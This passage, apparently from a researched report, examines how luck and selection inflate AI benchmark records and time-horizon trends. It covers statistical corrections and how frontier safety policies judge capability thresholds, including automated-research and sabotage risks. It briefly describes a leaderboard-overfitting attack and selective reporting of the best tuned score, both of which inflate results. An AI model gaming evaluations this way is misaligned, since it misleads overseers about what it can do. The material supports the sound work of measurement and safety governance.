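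| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates are within the old 95% intervals, but the one for the November version of GPT-4 is just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

Revising the test moved the date when a model first reached a time horizon of at least two hours 113 days earlier. On the old test, the first model to do so was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. On the new test, it was o3, released on 16 April 2025. However, o3 passed two hours by only one minute, and its interval runs from 74 to 201 minutes.

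METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. The typical change in a model's time horizon was about 28%, or a third of a doubling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. New attempts at the same tasks, together with the change in software, can therefore shift a model's measured time horizon by more than a month of progress.

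The new test also shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, because its estimates were lower for early models and higher for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In Costa's comparison of the two versions, described earlier, the new one stretches differences between models by a factor of about 1.2. That stretch alone would shorten the doubling time to about 137 days, which accounts for most of the change.

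In March 2026, METR examined another source of error, the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because these times are so noisy, the winner's curse affects tasks as well as models, and the tasks that appear longest tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated.

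Tasks whose lengths are overestimated make the strongest models' time horizons too long, since only these models succeed at the longest tasks. METR estimated that correcting for this could cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours by 25–40%, equivalent to 54 to 97 days of progress, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The correction made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the error would also make the recent trend too steep.

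Other choices also matter most for the strongest models. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done unusually well on five public research tasks. METR saw no sign that the model had memorised them. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

The January note argues that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any one model's time horizon. According to the note, it is pointless to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, which is a lead of 18 or 34 days at the current pace. Time horizons have grown so much since 2019 that the slope is almost the same whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. This is a good argument against worrying about luck in individual scores, but the January revision shows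 that changing the tasks can still change the slope.

### Has progress really accelerated?

Epoch AI's analysis of the 17 record-setting models up to December 2025 found that progress sped up in 2024. It fitted two connected straight lines, testing 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

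To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI drew new sets of models at random from the original data, allowing repeats, and recalculated the frontier each time. The ratio's 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1. Each model is missing from about 37% of the draws, so the result doesn't depend on any single lucky record. But the method doesn't vary the models' scores, and only six of the 17 records came before the bend.

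Luck could produce a false acceleration if the lift grew faster after the bend than before it. The extra slope added about 11.5 points between April 2024 and the last record in November 2025. With noise of 1.8 points, luck could add that much only if the number of equally good models grew from one to several billion.

The next table gives rough estimates of the true slopes under less extreme assumptions. We get them by subtracting the yearly change in the lift from the measured slope.

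| Assumption | Slope before the bend | Slope after the bend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in the lift | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Nearly tied models rise from 5 to 20 after the bend | 8.3 | 14.7 | 1.76 |
| Nearly tied models rise from 1 to 100 after the bend | 8.3 | 12.7 | 1.5 |
| Noise falls throughout, with 5 nearly tied models | 10.5 | 16.8 | 1.6 |

The last row uses the published intervals, which imply that noise fell from about 8.3 points for the first models to 3.9 at the bend and 2.1 at the end. Falling noise flattens the earlier slope more than the later one, which exaggerates the acceleration. The row probably overstates this effect, because few developers had competitive models in 2022. Even so, the later slope is about 60% steeper than the earlier one.

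A bigger concern is that this kind of method can easily report an acceleration that didn't happen. Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They had set the alarm threshold at a ratio of two, and their real data gave 1.95. They advise combining the method with other evidence.

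Epoch AI provided some of that evidence in April 2026, when it compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data on four measures of capability. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, and reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast.

These conclusions held for four ways of choosing the data. One used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, which greatly reduces selection for lucky scores. Another used the sloping lines between records, described earlier, to correct for more frequent releases.

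The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. If a growing number of models had caused the acceleration on the other measures, we would expect to see it on WeirdML too. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have concentrated on training models for tasks with automatically checkable answers, in settings less restricted than WeirdML's. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

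A change in noise is also unlikely to explain the faster growth in METR's data. On the new test, the upper end of the interval is 4.7 times the lower end for the November 2023 GPT-4 and 4.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later. Errors in task lengths are a more serious possibility, since METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

The acceleration therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain. Luck might account for part of the 1.85 ratio, though not most of it.

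### The record of November 2026

Epoch AI fitted its trend line to models released by June, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 tested the trend. The line gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. The new record was close to the top of this range and about five months ahead of the line.

Ordinary selection can't explain the gap, because the trend line is fitted to record scores, which already include the usual upward bias from selection. With noise of 1.8 points, an independent error of six points or more would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

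On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Models from two developers are very unlikely to have both got such large independent boosts. A shared error is still possible. Both models are about 24 points above GPT-5, so if the index stretches that part of the scale by 10%, both scores are more than two points too high.

Two high scores also don't prove that the trend has become steeper. The 90% range applies only to the next record, but each model released after June was another chance for a score near the top of that range.

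### Forecasts that depend on the first crossing

Epoch AI's September trend reaches an ECI score of 180 in mid-September 2027. A forecaster using the trend to predict when any model will first score 180 doesn't need to correct for the usual lift from noise and selection, because it is present both in the record scores behind the trend and in the score that will settle the forecast. The first model with a true capability of 180 could arrive up to about 1.8 months later than the trend indicates.

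Other uncertainties are much larger. For 1 January 2027, the trend's 90% range is 166.2 to 176.4, which covers almost nine months of progress at the current pace.

Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched past data about equally well. On average, the steady exponential curve reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028, while one of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027. For a time horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour steady or only slightly accelerating growth.

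The next table compares how much different choices could move a forecast for a one-month time horizon. The first three rows start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and count a month as 167 working hours.

| Choice or error | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|
| Luck in the highest of five equally good models | 2.6 months |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 1.8–3.2 months |
| Doubling time of 165 days instead of 131 | 4.2 months |
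| Steady growth instead of an accelerating curve | 10 months |

Luck in the top score is therefore one of the smaller problems for a long-range forecast. It matters more when a threshold is close, because a single model can settle the question. The date can also depend on which test the question uses. A question about the first two-hour time horizon would have resolved to August 2025 on METR's old test and April 2025 on the new one. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a question about a one-month time horizon would need a test that doesn't yet exist.

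Costa's 2026 audit of forecasting evidence recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast state:

- exactly what they are predicting
- the benchmark's version, and how its scores relate to those of earlier versions
- the model, tools, grader and computing budget
- which data support the trend and which are missing
- how far the sources depend on one another
- how they will check the forecast later, including after the test changes

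Forecasters should also say whether a later correction to a score can change the result.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 public measurements in the audit came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. These 52 share tasks, procedures and methods of analysis, so an error in the test could affect all of them in similar ways. Costa could compare only seven systems across two versions of the test, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a stretch in the scale of about 25%. To detect a 10% stretch as reliably, METR would need to test about 31 systems on both versions.

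## How can the bias be corrected?

The simplest correction is to test the winning model again on new questions, because the new score was not used to choose the winner. If retesting isn't possible, analysts can estimate how much luck raised the winning score and subtract that amount. Organisers can also update a leaderboard only after clear improvements, or define the frontier so that it depends less on one score. These remedies cost money, reduce precision, or delay recognition of a model that really is far ahead.

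### Retesting the winner

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model whose true capabilities average 60%, with a standard deviation of two points. On a 400-question test, luck moves each score by about 2.4 points. If the developer picks the version with the highest score, that score will be 2.9 points too high on average. Retesting that version on 400 new questions gives a score without this bias.

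The developer should report only the second score. Averaging the two would leave half the bias. If the developer instead retested the top five versions and reported the highest new score, luck would influence the choice again.

A developer with no new questions can also remove the bias by splitting the old ones, using 200 to choose a version and the other 200 to score it. But the chosen version is on average 0.4 points worse, because the developer has less evidence for the choice, and the standard error of the reported score rises from 2.4 to 3.5 points. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) makes the same objection to methods that split the data or add noise before choosing.

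A retest measures the winner, which may not be the best model. If two models' true scores are one standard deviation of noise apart, the winner's retest score is on average 0.24 standard deviations below the true frontier.

### Shrinking scores towards the group

The shrinkage formula used earlier for choosing between training runs also works for a group of models:

corrected score = group average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (measured score − group average)

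τ² is the variance of true capability, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Analysts can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured scores. The table shows this calculation for the five scores in the first example (58, 63, 55, 67 and 59), which have an average of 60.4 and a variance of 21.8.

| Questions in the test | σ² | Estimated τ² | Share of the lead kept | Corrected top score |
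|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 0 | 0% | 60.4 |
| 200 | 12 | 9.8 | 45% | 63.4 |
| 400 | 6 | 15.8 | 72% | 65.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 21.6 | 99% | 66.9 |

The measured top score is 67 in every row, but it is good evidence of a capability above 65 only if the test is long. With just five models, the estimate of τ² is very rough.

Shrinkage can also change the ranking of models tested on different numbers of questions. If the group average is 60 and τ is three points, a score of 67 on 100 questions shrinks to 61.9, while a score of 66 on 1,000 questions shrinks to 64.7.

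Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, also tried a method other than shrinkage to lower the top scores. For the Kaggle obesity contest, they cropped the distribution of scores at a point where a simulated contest with correlated errors would, on average, produce the actual winning score. They estimated the best true accuracy at 90.62% this way, close to the 90.50% from shrinkage.

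When models improve over time, analysts should shrink scores towards a trend, because shrinking them towards a fixed average would make every new model's score too low. For example, Epoch AI's trend line predicted an ECI score of 168 for November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. If the standard deviation is two points for true capabilities around the line and 1.8 points for the noise, the corrected score is 171.3.

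If those assumptions hold, the corrected score is right on average, even for a model we noticed only because it scored highest. But if Claude Fable 5.2's true capability is 174, the correction makes it look 2.7 points weaker than it is, a gap equal to more than two months of progress. Shrinkage assumes large leaps are unlikely, so it is least reliable when a developer has made one.

### Inference designed for winners

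*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval fails for the winner because we are most likely to select a model when its score is unusually high. The sets of plausible winners in *The Leaderboard Lottery* show which models might be best but don't correct the top score.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, developed estimates and intervals that do. Their conditional method asks how high the winner's score would usually be, given that it won. With independent normal errors, winning means scoring above the runner-up, so the method ignores all possible scores below that point. The corrected estimate is the true capability μ that solves:

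P(new score > winning score | new score > runner-up's score, true capability = μ) = 1/2

This estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The next table gives the correction when noise has a standard deviation of two points.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up (points) | Amount to subtract from the winning score (points) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 |
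| 0.2 | 13.7 |

The top model's score needs almost no correction when its lead is clear. The correction can be implausibly large in a near tie, because a much weaker model that won through extreme luck would also be expected to lead by only a tiny margin.

Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method. It first builds intervals wide enough to contain every model's true capability with very high probability, such as 99.5%. It then applies the conditional correction, restricted to capabilities inside the winner's interval. With ten models and noise of two points, this limits the correction to about seven points. For 95% coverage overall, the second step needs coverage of 0.95/0.995, or 95.5%. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, if the errors are independent and normal, the lower limit of the result depends only on the winner's lead over the runner-up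 and the number of models.

Unlike shrinkage, these methods don't assume anything about how true capabilities are distributed. But they need roughly normal errors and good estimates of the errors' sizes and correlations. Their intervals can also be too wide to be useful when several models are nearly tied.

### When developers tune on the benchmark

Developers often try many prompts or programs on a benchmark and report the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for this called SIREN, which works as follows:

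1. Finish the tuning and fix a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take questions that the tuning process didn't use, and split them at random into two halves.
3. Use the scores on the first half to give each candidate a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Use the weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

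To get an interval, SIREN randomly reweights the questions many times. This accounts for the noise in the second-half scores and the effect of the first half on the weights, without further tuning.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 176 combinations of subject (mathematics or law), 11 open-weight models, two tuning methods and four computing budgets. They calculated a reference score for each combination by applying SIREN's rule to 100,000 random splits. The highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and tuning method, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it. SIREN's estimates also correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 167 combinations, while the highest score did so in 109.

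These results exaggerate SIREN's advantage. In the main experiments, its weights were almost equal, so it reported something close to the candidates' average score. If nine candidates score 30% and one scores 40%, the best one gets a weight of only 11%, and SIREN reports about 31%. A developer who plans to use the best candidate wants to know how well that one will do. Much of the gap between the best score and SIREN's estimate therefore comes from averaging in the weaker candidates rather than from correcting for luck.

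When Zhang and colleagues judged each method by its own rule for choosing candidates, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. But this comparison uses scores on the full set of questions as the true values, so it can't measure the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the set.

Their simulation of equally good candidates is a fairer test, because the weights don't affect the true answer. With 50 candidates and 500 questions, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

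Another approach is to subtract the amount by which luck is expected to raise the best score, given the number of candidates tried. This can subtract too much when the candidates are similar prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Correcting for the full number overshot so much that it was worse than no correction.

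Those estimates may be too low in some cases. The largest bias in the same study was 8.8 points, with 100 prompts and 100 questions. Under the normal formula, a bias that large would require at least 16 independent prompts.

### Updating only after a clear improvement

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a leaderboard for contests in which people submit repeatedly and learn from their scores. A new submission replaces the current best only if it beats it by a margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, so the contestant learns almost nothing from small random changes.

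In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. For two models that score about 80% on 500 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin is 1.8 points. If luck did not affect the current record, an equally good model has about a 16% chance of replacing it, and a model that is truly 1.8 points better has a 50% chance.

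Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with a simple attack. They submitted random answers to a test with 4,000 hidden labels, kept those that happened to score well, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined answers appeared much better than chance, though they were no better than chance on other questions. On the Ladder, the error in the reported score was no larger than expected from the luckiest random submission.

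They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest to predict photo quality through the Ladder. The top ten changed only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Ladder therefore protected against the attack and had little effect on the ranking in an honest contest.

However, the Ladder doesn't remove the winner's curse. Once a submission passes the margin, the leaderboard shows its measured score, including any luck. The method is also weaker if one contestant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

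On a frontier chart, this rule would remove very small steps, such as GPT-5 Pro's lead over GPT-5. Real progress in small steps would still appear eventually, because each new model is compared with the last accepted record. If each ECI score had independent noise of 1.8 points, the margin would be about 2.5 points, or roughly two months of progress.

### Reporting the expected best of n trials

To show how much a result depends on the number of trials, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the expected best score for each number, which a developer can calculate from trials it has already run:

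expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × (share of trials scoring at most v)^n − v × (share scoring below v)^n

Suppose five trials score 70, 71, 72, 74 and 78. The formula gives 73.0 for one trial, 74.5 for the best of two and 76.5 for the best of five. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased, because the formula can count the same trial twice, and derived an unbiased one. For the best of two, the unbiased estimate averages the better score over all ten pairs of different trials, which gives 74.9.

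The number of trials can decide which method looks better. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, Dodge and colleagues found that a simple statistical model had a higher expected score than a neural network with fewer than ten trials, but a lower one with more. They also tried to match the published score of a question-answering model. Their expected best score reached it after 55 trials, which took about 18 days of computing on a graphics processor.

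These curves make comparisons fairer because readers can compare methods at the same number of trials. But each score still contains measurement noise, so the expected best score does too. The curves also can't predict results for more trials than were run.

### Other definitions of the frontier

Analysts could also replace the maximum with a measure that depends less on one model, such as the second or third highest score, the average of the top three, or a line fitted so that a tenth of models lie above it. Another option is a latent trend, an estimate of the underlying capability of all models over time.

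The table compares the measures in two situations. The first two columns of numbers show how many standard deviations of independent noise each measure would be above the truth if all the models were equally good. In the last column's situation, one model is truly ten points ahead of all the others, which improve by one point a month. The column shows how long each measure takes to reach a threshold halfway between that model and the others, ignoring noise.

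| Definition of the frontier | Excess with 10 equal models | Excess with 100 equal models | Delay in noticing the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Second highest | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5 months |
| Third highest | 0.7 | 1.9 | 5 months |
| Average of the top three | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 months |
| Line with a tenth of models above it | about 1.3 | about 1.3 | about 5 months |
| Latent trend from all models | 0 | 0 | about 5 months |

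Using the second highest score removes a third of the excess with ten equal models but only about a seventh with 100, because when many models are nearly tied, several of them will have scored high by luck.

The second highest score reaches the level of a record only when another model beats that record, so it lags by as long as the record stands. On Epoch AI's index, it would have reached GPT-4's level almost a year late. For later leaders, the median delay would have been about seven weeks. A developer could shorten the delay by releasing two versions of the same model, but their errors might be closely related.

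The fitted line's excess doesn't grow with the number of models, and analysts can reduce it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. If the measured scores have a variance of 13 and noise accounts for 4 of that, the true standard deviation is 3 points instead of 3.6. The line should then be 3.8 points above the average instead of 4.6.

A latent trend removes the most noise, but it describes typical models. Small or cheap models can lower the trend even if the best models keep improving. Analysts can add each model's deviation from the trend, shrunk to account for noise, but like the shrinkage method, this can understate real leaps.

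Retesting the top-scoring model is usually a better way to measure what AI can do than any of these alternatives, because it can show that a model is exceptional before others catch up. A latent trend or fitted line is more useful for measuring the pace of progress, since no single model matters much for that.

### What a published record needs to include

A reader can't apply these corrections to a bare top score. The most useful information is:

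| Information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Number of variants and runs tried, with all their scores | Calculating the expected best of n trials, estimating τ², and correcting for the runner-up's score |
| Result on each question for every variant and run | Calculating standard errors and correlations, making paired comparisons, and splitting the questions again |
| Rule for choosing the reported result | Telling whether a score is an average, the best of several runs or a retest, and whether the developer stopped after a good result |

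Developers can publish results for each question without revealing the questions, by giving each one a number and marking it right or wrong.

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Only 10% reported the number of trials, 10% the distribution of scores, and 14% how they had searched for the best settings.

Without this information, the right correction could be anything from zero to several points. Suppose a developer reports 80% on a 500-question test. If it tested one variant once, the score needs no correction for selection. If it chose the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants with independent errors, the best estimate of that variant's true accuracy is about 76%.

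## What counts as a crossing in frontier safety policies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by what a model could do in the world rather than by a fixed test score, and company officials decide whether a model has crossed one. In several recent cases, a company strengthened its safeguards because it couldn't rule out a capability, without concluding that the model had it.

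A lucky score can't trigger these policies by itself, but it can affect the officials' judgement, especially when the evidence is close to the threshold. Some commitments also depend on what other developers have built or released, so one company's crossing can change what another has to do.

### How the three companies define thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the current version in early December. It has four main thresholds:

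- AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- AI that people rely on so heavily that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results
- AI that could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers

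None of these includes a test score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them in place during development.

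Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built mainly around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the board's members. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks.

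Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at any time, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had not done so for the August report.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. A board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind also relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

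Policies often leave out how to test a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on accountability in the policies of 12 companies. Nine of those policies addressed how often to run evaluations, and only seven addressed elicitation.

### When is progress twice as fast?

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is unusual because it can apply to a trend instead of a single model. One way to meet it is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

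- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold increase overall. At double the rate, the increase in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on computing power.

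For Anthropic, the current pace must be double each of two baselines. The first is the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The second is the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.

The second baseline is a maximum, so luck tends to make it too high. Suppose the true pace was always 10 points a year, and Anthropic measured it over five separate one-year periods. If each model's score has independent noise of 1.8 points, a one-year change has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The fastest of the five periods would show 13 points a year on average, and the threshold would be 26 instead of 20. With three-year periods, it would be about 22. Taking the maximum therefore delays this crossing, although it makes models cross a fixed score sooner. Requiring a run of several generations reduces the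 error.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher. AI could reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The two companies could observe the same acceleration and correctly reach different conclusions about whether their thresholds had been crossed.

### Safety margins and early warnings

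A company that tests only occasionally might miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's original policy therefore called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the buffer covers about ten months of progress, or five months at double that pace.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It replaced the policy's fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further development would affect capabilities. The current policy has no numerical margin, although Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible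 for automated research.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds designed to trigger before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safety measures before a model reaches that level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. A model can therefore cross an alert threshold, which calls for preparation, well before anyone concludes that it is dangerous.

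OpenAI treats the performance its testers get from a model as a lower bound on its capability, because outsiders may later find better prompts and tools. This is reasonable when the concern is weak elicitation, but the highest of several noisy scores can overstate true capability.

### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define risk tiers and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin to account for uncertainty, which can arise because testers might have failed to bring out a model's full ability or because similar assessments were wrong in the past. The code doesn't set the size of the margin.

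California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't require a particular margin, error bar or number of test runs.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

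A developer could therefore comply with either set of rules whether it compares a threshold with an average score, a best score or something else. The EU code at least requires the developer to consider how wrong the result might be.

### How the scoring rule can decide a result

Suppose a developer treats a model solving 25 of 50 tasks as a warning sign. Its model always solves 18 of them, solves each of another ten half the time, and never solves the other 22. The developer runs the whole test ten times.

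| Scoring rule | Expected result | Does the model reach 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | 23.0 | Very unlikely |
| Best of ten runs | 25.4 | Yes, about 85% of the time |
| Tasks solved in at least one run | 28.0 | Almost certainly |

The model is the same in every row, so a threshold of 25 means little unless the developer also states the scoring rule. Anthropic used to specify more of its testing in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

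In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, where a model makes several attempts and the best one counts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much capability as a result.

Tests become less useful once models solve nearly all the tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't use the tests to put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on previous trends and information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures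 of success.

Anthropic had a similar problem. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements.

Staff opinion is a weak substitute for tests. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey behind that conclusion weak evidence.

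### Safeguards without a clear crossing

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter measures against theft and misuse, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had passed the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model's knowledge had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

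Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its highest threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It announced this the next day.

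When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around thresholds. Quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that a model's biological risks were low, but they didn't show that the risks were high. That month, Anthropic also determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. But it found a crossing increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and the judgment more subjective than it would have liked, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

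In these decisions, the company acts when it no longer has strong evidence that a model is safe, rather than waiting for strong evidence that it is dangerous. A noisy test can therefore lead to safeguards even without a high score, because more noise makes it harder to rule out a capability.

Companies can also change the threshold, so the date of a first crossing depends on which version of the policy applies. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people who might make such weapons, while the new wording covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models might significantly help such people but didn't meet the new threshold.

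### Anthropic's determination of November 2026

Anthropic's August risk report concluded that AI was not yet doubling the pace of progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident about this than before. The private version of the report expressed more uncertainty than the public one, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible.

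In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. However, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

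METR also made its own assessment of progress up to October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its estimate and several others:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | about 1.7 |
| The same estimate with more internal models included | about 1.9 |
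| METR's overall assessment | about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |

METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 shows that the result depends partly on which models analysts include. The additional models may be better, since companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, but including more models also raises the chance that one gets a high score by luck.

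METR's range is far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the August figure was about as uncertain, and was equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, there was about a 48% chance that the true acceleration was above 2. An estimate of 2.03 would have raised that chance only to 52%.

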